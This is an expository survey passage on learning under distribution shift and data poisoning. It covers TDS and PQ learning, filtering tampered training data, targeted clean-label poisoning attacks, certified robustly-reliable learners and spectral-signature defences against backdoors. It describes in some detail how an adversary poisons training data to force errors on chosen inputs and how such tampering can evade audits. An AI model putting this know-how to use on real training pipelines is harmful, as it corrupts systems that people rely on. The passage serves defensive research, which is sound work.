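An abstaining test chooses between two fully known sources. A classifier has to find a rule among a great many, but it can also be allowed to refuse. Several models of learning include this option in their definitions, with conditions that closely match the minor-or-detectable guarantee.

In most of these models, the adversary tampers with the inputs the classifier will be used on, not the examples it learned from. A classifier trained on patients at one hospital may do badly at another where the patients differ, and even worse if an adversary picks the patients. Researchers call any such difference distribution shift, whether or not it is deliberate.

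### Rejecting the whole file

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a model known as TDS learning. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution, which may be anything. It then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. With ρ for the allowed error and δ for the failure probability, two conditions must hold:

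- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ρ of inputs from the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness limits false alarms, and soundness limits undetected harm. An adversary may replace every test input. The guarantees can allow this because they assume that the training examples are trustworthy and that the same rule labels the training and test inputs.

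The learner has to limit its check to differences between the training and test distributions that could affect the classifier. It can't measure its error on the test inputs, because they have no labels. It also can't check in general that the two distributions are close, because even in simple cases that takes a number of examples exponential in the number of coordinates.

If the labels may follow different rules in training and testing, some error is unavoidable. If an adversary reversed every test label but left the inputs alone, the learner could not detect the change, and a classifier that was perfect in training would always be wrong. The standard measure of this problem is λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is 0 if one rule fits both sets and 1 if the labels are reversed. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error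 of order λ is unavoidable, and their general method guarantees 32λ + ρ. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to at most 2λ plus a term of order ρ for many of the same rules. At λ = 1%, the λ term falls from 32% to 2%.

### Matching moments

The simplest example is a halfspace, a rule that labels patients "ill" on one side of a flat boundary and "healthy" on the other. Suppose each patient has d readings and the training inputs are Gaussian with average 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

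A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, and its degree is the number of factors. For the Gaussian, the averages of x₁, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The moment-matching learner works as follows:

1. It computes all the moments of the test inputs up to some degree.
2. It rejects if any of them differs noticeably from the Gaussian value.
3. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels, written as +1 and −1, and classifies new inputs by the polynomial's sign.

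Suppose a patient is ill if their readings, combined along some direction v, exceed 5. If the readings follow a standard Gaussian distribution, only about one patient in 3.5 million is ill, so a training set of 100,000 will almost certainly contain only healthy people. The learner then has no information about v and labels everyone "healthy". An adversary could fill the test set with ill patients, and the learner wouldn't know which direction to check to find them.

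The moments limit the share of ill test patients without revealing v. Let s be a patient's position along v. The quantity (s/5)⁴ is never negative and is more than 1 for every ill patient, so its average is at least the share of ill patients. Since s is a weighted sum of the coordinates, the average of s⁴ is a weighted sum of moments of degree four. If those moments match the Gaussian ones, the average of s⁴ is 3 in every direction, so at most 3/625, or 0.48%, of the test patients are ill. If the sixth-degree moments also match, the limit falls to 0.096%. The drawback is the number of moments, since 100 coordinates have about 4.6 million of them up to degree four.

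In the general argument, the unknown rule f lies between two polynomials, p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up, and the average of (p_up − p_down)² over the training distribution must be small. These sandwiching polynomials only have to exist, and the learner doesn't need to know them. The learner fits its own polynomial, p.

1. On the training distribution, p is close to f and f is close to p_down, so the average of (p − p_down)² is small.
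2. Both (p − p_down)² and (p_up − p_down)² are themselves polynomials, so their averages depend only on moments. If the moments match, both averages are small on the test inputs too.
3. On the test inputs f still lies between p_down and p_up, so it is close to p_down and therefore to p.
4. Wherever the sign of p disagrees with f, the squared difference (p − f)² is at least 1. The error rate is therefore at most the average of (p − f)², which is small.

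The sandwich has to hold for every possible input. A polynomial that approximated f only on average could be far from f where Gaussian inputs rarely occur, and an adversary would choose test inputs there.

For halfspaces in general, moment matching alone needs a degree of order 1/ρ², and the running time is about d to that power. At ρ = 10%, the exponent is of order 100. Klivans and colleagues reduce the exponent to order log(1/ρ) by treating two cases separately. If nearly all the training labels are the same, the learner always predicts that label and checks the moments, as in the example. If both labels are common enough, the learner can locate the boundary precisely. It then counts the test inputs in the disagreement region, where two boundaries compatible with its estimate would give different labels, and accepts if there are few.

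In two dimensions, if the learner knows the direction of a boundary through the centre to within one degree, the disagreement region is a pair of thin wedges containing 1.1% of Gaussian points. With 10,000 coordinates, the same uncertainty puts about 92% of the points in the disagreement region, because they lie about 100 from the centre and a slight rotation moves the boundary a long way at that distance. The learner then has to locate the boundary far more precisely, which takes more training examples.

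### Accepting shifts that do no harm

Moment matching can also fail by rejecting a shift too small to matter. Suppose someone types one reading as 100 instead of 1.00 in a test file of a million patients. That entry adds 100 to the fourth moment of its coordinate, which should be 3, so the learner rejects the file even though the error can affect at most one answer in a million. This doesn't violate completeness, which applies only when the two distributions are identical.

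*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) requires more of a tolerant learner, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test inputs is at most θ. The paper's learner requires only that, for every low-degree polynomial p, the average of p² on the test inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its average in training, rather than that the moments match. The sandwich argument still works because it only needs certain squares that are small in training to stay small on the test inputs.

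If some polynomial breaks this limit, the learner finds a cut-off beyond which test inputs are far more common than training inputs would be, removes the test inputs beyond it as outliers, and checks again. In the example, a cut-off of 10 on the mistyped reading would remove one patient and almost no genuine values. This method extends the spectral filter for averages from directions to polynomials, and it works for any share of outliers. The learner rejects only if it has to remove too many inputs.

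The error is at most 2θ + ρ, plus a term of order λ. With θ = 5%, the learner ignores the typing error, but its classifier may be wrong on 10% plus ρ of the test inputs. When the classifier is in use, it must still label the outliers that the filter sets aside, and it may label them wrongly.

The same learner accepts any test distribution under which no event is more than twice as probable as in training. For example, it accepts data from a clinic that treats only the older half of the training population, even though the clinic's distribution is at distance 0.5 from the training distribution.

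Some harmless shifts are even larger. Suppose a patient is ill when a single reading is above 1.02, but the learned classifier uses a threshold of 1.00. If the test readings form two clusters, around −3 and +3, each as broad as the single Gaussian used in training, the distance between the test and training distributions is about 0.8. The classifier still makes almost no mistakes because hardly any patient has a reading between 1.00 and 1.02, though it would be wrong about every patient if all the readings were 1.01.

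Universal learners accept a whole family of such shifts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give one for rules that combine k halfspaces, such as "ill if all k readings are above their limits". It assumes Gaussian training inputs and a rule that makes neither answer too rare. Its test checks that few test inputs lie close to the learned boundary and that the test inputs are not too spread out. It accepts every distribution whose fourth moment and density are below fixed limits along every direction, including distributions with several peaks or heavy tails.

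These two checks are enough because the rules are shaped so that any point not too far from the centre has many nearby points with the same true label. If the classifier were wrong at such a point, and the point were well away from the classifier's boundary, it would also be wrong on many of the point's neighbours. Those errors would cover a noticeable share of the Gaussian distribution, which training has already ruled out. So the classifier can be wrong only near its boundary or far from the centre, and an adversary who puts test inputs in either place will fail one of the checks.

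The checks take time polynomial in d, k and 1/ρ, so a hospital with modest computers could run them on a classifier that someone else trained. Training is much slower, and its running time grows exponentially in k⁵/ρ. The universal learner also tolerates only an exponentially small λ. The slower test that Chandrasekaran and colleagues use for their 2λ bound compares moments weighted by the classifier's answers. It tolerates a λ of order ρ but is complete only for test inputs distributed like the training inputs.

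### Refusing single inputs

Rejecting a whole test file is drastic if only part of it is strange. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced, the learner outputs a classifier and a selector that decides, for each input, whether the classifier should answer. P and Q stand for the training and test distributions. With high probability, both of these have to hold:

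- The chance that a test input gets an answer and the answer is wrong is at most ρ.
- The chance that the selector refuses an input from the training distribution is at most ρ.

Without the second condition, the selector could refuse every input. The condition also limits refusals on the test inputs to ρ plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If 20% of incoming mail is of a kind never seen in training and ρ is 1%, the selector refuses at most 21% of the mail, whereas a TDS learner may reject all of it.

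*Beyond Perturbations* proves that refusals stay rare on fresh inputs from the training distribution by considering a random split of 2n such inputs into a training half and a fresh half. If a given selector would refuse s of them, the chance that all s land in the fresh half is at most 2⁻ˢ. So the chance that a given selector refuses none of 2,000 training inputs but at least 1% of 2,000 fresh ones is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The learner chooses its selector after seeing the data, so it needs enough examples for the bound to hold across all the selectors it might have chosen.

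In another version of PQ learning, an adversary sees the test inputs and may replace any number of them. The learner must answer nearly all the inputs the adversary left unchanged and make few mistakes on the inputs it answers.

The first PQ learners relied on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on a labelled file, a task that is NP-hard even for very simple rules. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient methods for several kinds of rule, including halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, by using their outlier removal as the selector. But if no rule fits both sets of labels, the best achievable error is of order √λ for learners that refuse single inputs, compared with λ for TDS learning. At λ = 1%, these are 10% and 1%, ignoring constants. Goel and colleagues also warn that refusals may be unfair if the refused inputs come largely from minority groups, and neither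 PQ condition counts this unfairness as an error.

### Why rejecting everything is no easier

A PQ learner can easily be turned into a tolerant TDS learner by rejecting the whole file when the selector refuses too large a share of the test inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reverse conversion can be done efficiently if the TDS learner works for every training distribution, although a TDS learner gives only a single verdict on a whole file and doesn't point to any particular input.

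If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ conditions with no refusals. A rejection is also informative, because the learner is very likely to accept inputs from the training distribution. Suppose it uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 9% of the time, but would accept 99% of the time if they all came from the training distribution. If the test inputs are replaced one at a time with inputs from the training distribution, the acceptance rate rises by 90 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by 0.09 points or more. At that position, the learner's verdict is very weak evidence of which distribution a single input came from.

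The reduction uses such hints to divide the possible inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again inside each. It continues until every region is of one of these kinds:

- The TDS learner accepts there, and its classifier for that region gives the answers.
- The region contains almost only test inputs, and the selector refuses them.
- The region contains almost only training inputs, so any answer will do, because test inputs rarely land there.

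The training distribution gives each refused region at most ρ times the probability that the test distribution gives it, so the selector refuses at most a fraction ρ of all training inputs.

Standard boosting, the usual way to combine weak hints, would not work here because it gives some examples more weight than others, and a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted inputs may do badly on the original ones. Within a region, however, the inputs keep their original proportions, so an acceptance there still guarantees a low error.

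Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is computationally hard when the training data can follow any distribution, and this equivalence extends the result to TDS learning. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces in this setting would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas (rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or …"), which is a long-standing open problem. Assumptions such as Gaussian training inputs are therefore hard to avoid, even for a learner that may reject the entire file.

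A learner can avoid them if it can choose inputs and ask for their correct labels before it sees the test file. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently in the PQ model, whatever the two distributions are. It uses the labels to locate the boundary precisely and refuses to classify inputs too close to it.

### Filtering tampered training examples

All these learners assume that their training examples have not been tampered with. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tools when an adversary has tampered with both the inputs and the labels in the training file. The learner still needs unlabelled inputs from the clean distribution as a trusted reference.

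Learners that fit polynomials are especially easy to attack. At an input of 100, a fourth-degree polynomial can be of order 100 million, so one planted example can dominate the fit. Iterative polynomial filtering removes such examples first:

1. Among the low-degree polynomials whose average size on the reference inputs is small, find the one with the largest total over the training file.
2. If that total is small, stop, and fit a classifier to the remaining examples.
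3. Otherwise, find a cut-off beyond which the file contains at least R times as many inputs as the reference data predict. Remove those inputs and go back to step 1.

Apart from a small allowance for chance, at most one in every R removed examples is genuine. A larger R protects more genuine examples, but the later steps then need more accurate polynomials, which take longer to find.

Under strong contamination, with a tampered share ε, the classifier's error on clean data is at most 2ε + ρ. In general, no learner that outputs a fixed classifier can do better than 2ε, by the same two-worlds argument. For example, if invoices make up 2% of the mail, an adversary who can change 1% of the examples can mislabel half the invoices.

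The method works for any class of rules that low-degree polynomials approximate on average, as long as the tails of the input distribution are not too heavy. It doesn't need sandwiching polynomials. If a polynomial p approximates a rule with values +1 and −1, then p² averages about 1, and the filter keeps that average from rising much. The planted examples that survive can't make p large, so each does little more harm than a wrong label would.

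### When most of the training file is planted

The same paper also covers heavy contamination, in which the adversary may not remove genuine examples but may add so many false ones that the file becomes Q times as large. At Q = 10, 90% of the examples are planted. The guarantee is that the classifier's error on clean data is at most

Q × (smallest share of the whole file that any rule in the class gets wrong) + ρ.

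Suppose there are 10,000 genuine examples and 90,000 planted ones, and some halfspace fits all but 200 of the 100,000. The classifier's error is then at most 200/10,000, or 2%, plus ρ. If the best halfspace gets 5,000 wrong, the bound is 50% plus ρ, which guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

A single answer is possible here, whereas an estimate of an average could offer only a list of candidates when 90% of the points were bad. The genuine examples are all still in the file, so a rule that makes few mistakes on the whole file makes few on the genuine examples. To mislead the learner, the adversary has to add labels that contradict the genuine ones, and these contradictions show up as mistakes. The learner can count its classifier's mistakes on the filtered file and raise an alarm if there are too many, which gives a minor-or-detectable guarantee. The bound is close to the best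 possible, since no learner can guarantee less than half of the bound's first term for any class with more than trivial rules.

For heavy contamination, the rules do need sandwiching polynomials, which slows learning. The table gives running times for d coordinates and ρ = 10%, leaving out constants in the exponents.

| Rules | Clean inputs | Adversary changes a share ε | Adversary doubles the file |
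|---|---|---|---|
| All of k halfspaces at once | Gaussian | d^(log k) | d^(k⁶) |
| Logic circuits of depth t and size d | random bits | d^((log d)^(t−1)) | d^((log d)^O(t)) |
| Sign of a polynomial of degree k | Gaussian | d^(k²) | polynomial in d for each fixed k |
| Monotone rules | random bits | about 2^√d | at least 2^(a constant × d) |

Most of these are far from practical. With three halfspaces, k⁶ is already 729.

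A version of the filter that may refuse works much like a tolerant TDS learner. It rejects the training file if it has to remove more than a fraction θ + ρ/2 of the file. It accepts whenever the inputs come from a distribution within θ of the reference distribution. Its error on the distribution that produced the file is then at most θ + ρ above that of the best rule in the class.

The last row of the table shows a case where heavy contamination is much harder to handle than a limited tampered share. A rule on yes-or-no features is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the answer from yes to no. Suppose the true rule is one of two monotone rules, "always yes" or "always no". The adversary can double the file's size by adding fresh random inputs with the opposite label. The file then has the same distribution under both rules, so no learner can do better than guessing.

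Yet the guarantee would limit the error to ρ. Two labelled inputs can contradict a monotone rule only if one has every feature that the other has. With 100 random features, the probability that a given pair is related in this way is at most 2 × (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹³. In a file of 10,000 examples, the chance that any such pair exists is only about one in 30,000. If none does, some monotone rule fits all the labels, genuine and planted, and the first term of the bound is zero. No learner can guarantee an error of ρ with so few examples, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

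Monotone rules are also hard for TDS learners, which trust their training data but not their test inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that, for large d, any TDS learner that achieves error of at most 10% on these rules needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples. The same bound holds for convex regions with Gaussian inputs. Without distribution shift, learners for both classes need only about 2^√d steps.

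## Errors on one chosen input: when a minor change is not minor for its target

The guarantees for classifiers so far limit the error rate. A bank that decides 10,000 loan applications may regard a 1% error rate as minor, but probably not if one applicant could ensure that his own application was among the 100 errors. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses such an applicant as an example of a targeted attack, which is tampering meant to cause an error on one chosen input.

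The adversary in a targeted attack knows the target before it changes the training file, so it can prepare a different file for each target. Each classifier trained on these files may have a low error rate, even if the adversary could have succeeded on any input. A better measure of the danger is the attackable rate, the share of inputs on which the adversary would succeed if it targeted them individually.

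### Moving an error without adding one

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, give a simple example of the difference. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule in the class labels one interval positive and everything else negative. The true interval is empty, so every input is negative. The learner finds the longest gap between neighbouring training points and predicts positive inside it. This is an odd choice, but it fits the training data perfectly. With 1,000 points spread uniformly at random, the longest gap averages about 0.0075, so the learner is wrong on only about 0.75% of inputs.

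Suppose the adversary wants an error at 0.3, which lies in a gap of length 0.002. It adds about 157 points, all correctly labelled negative, to the other gaps until each is shorter than 0.002. The learner then wrongly predicts positive around 0.3, as the adversary wanted, even though its overall error rate has fallen from 0.75% to 0.2%.

The same attack works on every input that is not itself a training point, so the attackable rate is 100%. Some targets require far fewer added points than others. About 4% of inputs lie in gaps of at least 0.005, and attacking one of them takes at most about seven added points.

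A different learner avoids the problem by predicting positive only on the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, and nowhere if there are none. Correctly labelled additions can only extend this interval towards the true one, so they can remove errors but never create them. The attackable rate therefore equals the error rate.

Some classes of rules have no such safe learner. Blum and colleagues prove that, for straight boundaries in two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if the data may come arbitrarily close to the boundary and the adversary may add any number of correctly labelled points. A wide empty margin around the boundary makes learning possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The support vector machine, a standard method that puts the boundary as far as it can from both classes, needs exponentially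 many examples even if the margin is wide and the adversary may add only one point.

### When the attack shows

The labels are all correct, so checking them can't reveal the attack on the interval learner, but checking the inputs may. An auditor who knows that the inputs should be uniform would expect about 114 gaps longer than 0.002 in a clean file of 1,157 points, and the tampered file has none. Even the attack with seven points leaves evidence, since only about 0.15% of clean files of that size have no gap longer than 0.005. Neither check works unless the auditor knows how the inputs should be distributed.

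An adversary who may replace examples, rather than only add them, can hide much better. It can try to produce a file that looks like a clean file on which the learner happens to fail at the target. Suppose the adversary picks its target at random and the auditor doesn't know the target. Tampered files then have the same distribution as clean ones, except that each file's probability is weighted by the learner's error rate on it. The interval learner's error rate is the length of the longest gap, which varies little from file to file, so the total variation distance between tampered and clean files is only about 0.07. An alarm with a 1% false alarm rate therefore catches this adversary at most 8% of the time, even if the auditor knows that the inputs are uniform.

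An auditor who knew the target and its correct label could catch the error directly, but would then not need the classifier for that input.

### How few changes are enough

Replacing the whole file would be an expensive way to do this. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that a small share is enough against any deterministic learner. Suppose the learner gets the target wrong on a fraction q of clean files. An adversary who may replace

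√(n × ln(1/(qγ)))

of the n examples can make the learner get the target wrong with probability at least 1 − γ. With a million examples and both q and γ at 1%, this is about 3,000 replacements, or 0.3% of the file. All the new examples have correct labels.

The proof measures the distance between two files by the number of examples in which they differ. The set of files on which the learner fails has probability q. When examples are independent, concentration of measure implies that nearly every file lies within a distance of order √n from any set whose probability isn't tiny. The adversary only has to change the file it finds into the nearest one on which the learner fails.

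Coin tosses show the same effect. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, 5,117 heads or more turn up about 1% of the time. But changing at most 233 tosses is enough to bring 99% of all files to that count (the general formula allows for 303), because chance moves the count by only about 50. This chance variation is proportional to √n, and it also limits what an auditor can detect in a count of heads.

The theorem covers any bad event that depends on the training file, such as an error rate above some limit. In the hidden attack on the interval learner, the attacker turns a clean file into one with exactly the distribution of clean files on which the learner fails. A related inequality by Katalin Marton gives an upper bound on the average number of points this requires replacing. If the learner fails on a clean file of n points with probability q, the bound is √(n × ln(1/q)/2), or about 50 replacements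 for 1,000 points and q = 0.75%.

The adversary must see the whole file first. The theorem doesn't give a quick way to find the nearest failing file or show how many inputs have a q large enough to exploit. But that q can be extremely small. If the adversary may replace 1% of a million examples, the formula covers every target that the learner gets wrong on more than about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of clean files. A deterministic learner that resists such an adversary must therefore give answers that hardly ever depend on which examples it receives.

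### What a learner can still achieve

Gao and colleagues proved that every class of rules learnable without tampering is also learnable under targeted attack if the tampered share tends to zero as the file grows. Their simplest learner works if the adversary can't predict its random choices. When the adversary may change b of the n examples, the learner picks √(n/b) examples at random and trains only on those. The chance that they include a tampered one is at most √(b/n). With a million examples and b = 100, it trains on 100 examples, and all of them are genuine at least 99% of the time. This wastes nearly all the data, but as long as b/n tends to zero, the training sample keeps growing and the risk of including a tampered example keeps shrinking.

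If the adversary can change a fixed share of the file, however small, the result is very different. Gao and colleagues construct an example in three dimensions, with positive inputs on a circle above the centre of the space and negative inputs on a circle below it. A flat boundary through the centre separates them. To attack a target on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted boundary through the centre fits the altered labels perfectly, so the tampered file has the same distribution as a clean file from another rule in the class. Given enough data, any learner that works on clean files will learn the other rule and get the target wrong.

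When the tampered share ε is 1%, the two arcs together contain about 0.67% of the inputs, so each attack raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. The attackable rate, however, is close to 100%.

This impossibility applies to learners whose error on clean data tends to zero. Hanneke and colleagues found that a learner can do much better without that requirement. Their learner divides the file into about 7εn groups, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. At ε = 1%, a group has about 14 examples, of which on average only 0.1 come from the two arcs. Most of the classifiers are therefore trained without any flipped labels, and the majority vote is correct. However, those labels would also be outvoted if they were genuine.

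The error under targeted attack is then at most of order Dε, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Here D is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For flat boundaries through the centre, D equals the number of coordinates. When the adversary has no target, a learner can keep the error to about 2ε whatever D is, so the factor D comes from the targeting.

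A mail filter shows where the factor comes from. Suppose there are 20 rare kinds of message, each just under 2% of the mail, and one common kind. Each kind is either all spam or all legitimate, and the rules allow every combination. As with the invoices earlier, an adversary with ε = 1% can reverse half the labels of any one rare kind, so the learner can only guess whether that kind is spam. This affects at most 2% of the mail if the adversary has no target, but an adversary with a target can first see which kind it belongs to and then reverse labels of that kind. Nearly 40% of messages are of a rare kind, and the learner guesses wrong on half of those, so it gets about 20% of all targets wrong.

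Blum and colleagues earlier found the same relation for an adversary who can add at most t correctly labelled examples. For the hardest classes, a learner needs on the order of Dt/a examples to keep the attackable rate at or below a, so the attackable rate is about D times the tampered share.

### When no rule is perfect

These results assume that some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data. Suppose instead that messages of a certain kind are spam half the time, independently of anything the filter can see. Any filter is wrong on half of them. But an adversary can make a filter that follows the majority of its training labels wrong every time. If the target is spam, the adversary changes just enough labels to make "legitimate" the majority, and if the target is legitimate, it does the opposite. This takes on the order of √n changes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary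 can raise any deterministic learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule.

Randomness can help the filter resist tampering. Suppose the filter picks a threshold at random between 40% and 60%, and answers "spam" if the share of spam in the training labels is above it. An adversary with ε = 1% can move the share by one percentage point, which changes the answer only if the threshold lies within that point. The chance of this is at most 5%. The random threshold also causes some errors without tampering, for example when the true share of spam is 55% and the threshold is higher. With plenty of data, the two effects together add at most 7.5 percentage points to the error of the best rule.

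Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the best achievable excess error is of order √(Dε), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of the rule's training errors. For a single kind of message, the lower bound comes from how sharply a filter's output must change as the true share of spam crosses one half. The filter must almost always answer "legitimate" when that share is √ε below one half and "spam" when it is √ε above. Somewhere between these two shares, a shift of ε changes the answer with probability of order √ε, and the adversary attacks there.

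Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that the random choices need not be secret. In the threshold filter, for example, the source is fixed before the threshold is drawn, so even an adversary who sees the threshold can succeed only when the share of spam happens to be close to it. With shuffling, by contrast, an adversary who knows the seed can arrange the file to suit it.

### Predictions that carry a guarantee

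The loan applicant and the bank can't tell from a low attackable rate whether this particular decision is safe. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a learner that gives each answer with a share of the file. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the learner's class of rules and the adversary changed no more than that share.

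Suppose the training file contains 10,000 messages, and the filter has to classify a new one. The learner works as follows:

1. It finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on the file among those that call the new message spam. Say this rule makes 40 mistakes.
2. It does the same among the rules that call the message legitimate. Say the best of these makes 300.
3. It answers "spam", and certifies the answer for up to 299 changed examples, or 2.99% of the file.

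The true rule makes no mistakes on genuine examples, so every example in the file that it gets wrong has been tampered with. If the true rule called the message legitimate, there would have to be at least 300 tampered examples. More generally, if an adversary has changed at most a share ε of the file, the true rule disagrees with at most a share ε of it. If all the rules within that limit give the same answer for an input, that answer is correct, because the true rule is one of them.

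No learner can certify more, by the two-worlds argument. If two rules disagree about the target and differ on at most 2εn of the training examples, the adversary can relabel half of the examples where they differ so that the training data fits both rules equally well.

This is the minor-or-detectable guarantee for a single input, with a low certificate in place of an alarm. An adversary may still be able to force a low certificate on its target, but it can't cause a wrong answer with a high certificate. Certificates from voting ensembles guarantee less, only that tampering could not have changed the answer. That answer can still be wrong. For example, no tampering can change the answers of a spam filter that calls every message legitimate, but the filter is wrong about all spam.

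The share of inputs that get a useful certificate depends on the class. For flat boundaries through the centre and inputs spread uniformly over a ball in nine dimensions, Balcan and colleagues calculate that a learner with enough data can certify more than 80% of inputs against 1% tampering. Their bound weakens with the square root of the dimension and guarantees nothing beyond about 230 dimensions. The guarantee is also weaker if no rule in the class is perfect, because the learner can then certify a wrong answer, though only on inputs that every rule with a low error rate gets wrong.

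Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that flexible classes are a more serious problem. If two rules fit the file perfectly but disagree about an input, the learner has to abstain on it. In the interval example, the empty interval fits the file, and so does a tiny interval around any input that is not a training point. The learner therefore has to abstain on all those inputs, although the shortest-interval learner gets every one of them right.

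Their solution is to rank rules by complexity, for example by how often the label switches between negative and positive. The empty interval has no switches, while a rule that is positive only around 0.3 has two. The learner can then certify "negative" at 0.3, provided the true rule has fewer than two switches. Someone has to judge whether that condition is plausible, which can't be determined from the data.

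Certificates can also help the people affected by a classifier's decisions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how many label changes it takes to alter one prediction, and suggests using the result to contest a decision. An applicant the bank turned down could object that a few wrong labels would have been enough to reverse the outcome.

### Finding the inputs most at risk

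Neural networks can fit almost any labels, so a robustly-reliable learner based on them would nearly always have to abstain. A defender can still try to identify the inputs that are easiest to attack and protect those. Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026), a revision of the 2025 paper *Not All Samples Are Equal*. Their reason is that targeted attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level", which they assume without testing. The interval example suggests that this holds for a careful adversary but not for every adversary.

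Their main attack alters 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves the labels alone. The alterations are designed so that training on them pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer on one test image. In a first trial on 100 pictures of planes, with each of the nine wrong answers in turn, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight training runs for 59% of the combinations of picture and wrong answer, but in fewer than 40% of runs for 17% of them.

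To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each test image by how often it was classified correctly over the 40 passes of every run. They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each of the ten classes, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in eight training runs, for 72,000 attacks in all. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on high-scoring images and 94% on low-scoring ones. The network's confidence at the end of training could not replace this score. Two groups of planes both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the higher-scoring group and 91% on the other.

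The score was more useful against smaller attacks, as these results for pictures of dogs show:

| Share of training images altered | Success on high-scoring images | Success on low-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Some of the success on low-scoring images may not be due to the attack. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong answer, a clean network already gave the answer the adversary wanted. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later analysis but don't mention doing so for the main comparison.

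The score also predicts an attack's success less well for ordinary images than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the main attack was −0.14, although it was −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the score failed. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of attempts for the highest-scoring images and 25% for the lowest-scoring ones, so a defender who relied on the score would have protected the wrong images. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too few examples to learn each class well, which made the clean training record too noisy to be useful.

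## Filtering the training data of neural networks

Most of the guarantees so far depend on some knowledge of clean data, such as a bound on its variance or a trusted sample. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or web text, so a defender who filters a neural network's training data has to rely on something else. That choice largely determines whether harmful tampering can still be detected.

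### Filters fitted on clean and on tampered data

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied filtering with support vector machines, which are much simpler than neural networks and separate two classes with a flat boundary. An adversary who knows the clean data and the defence adds false examples. The defender discards every example too far from the average of its class and trains on the rest. In one version of the defence, the class averages come from clean data, so the adversary can't influence the filter.

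In that version, the defender can bound the damage from every possible attack at once. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, where the loss on an example is a penalty of at least 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. The trained classifier's total loss on the clean examples therefore can't exceed any other classifier's total loss on the whole filtered file. Suppose another classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean examples and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter would let through. If the adversary adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, the trained classifier's average loss on the clean examples is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, so it gets at most 8% of them wrong. Extending the bound to new examples requires assuming that errors on clean training examples are a good guide to errors on new ones, and that the filter discards few clean examples that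 matter.

With this much poisoned data, the upper bounds on error were 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attacks Steinhardt and colleagues could construct raised the error to no more than 4%. A film review dataset was much easier to attack, because text has many dimensions and many irrelevant features, which leave room for harmful examples close enough to the average to pass the filter. Adding 3% of false reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%.

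The filter was much weaker when it had to compute the class averages from the tampered data. The two image tasks were still provably safe with up to 5% added examples. With 30%, the adversary could shift the averages and so move the region that the filter accepted, and the error on ones and sevens reached 40%.

### Spectral signatures

A neural network offers another way to compare examples. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layers work out the label from that list. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the central step of the spectral filter, finding the direction of greatest variance, and apply it to these representations:

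1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most, and score each example by its squared position along that direction.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples in each class, one and a half times as many as the adversary could have planted, and train a new network from scratch.

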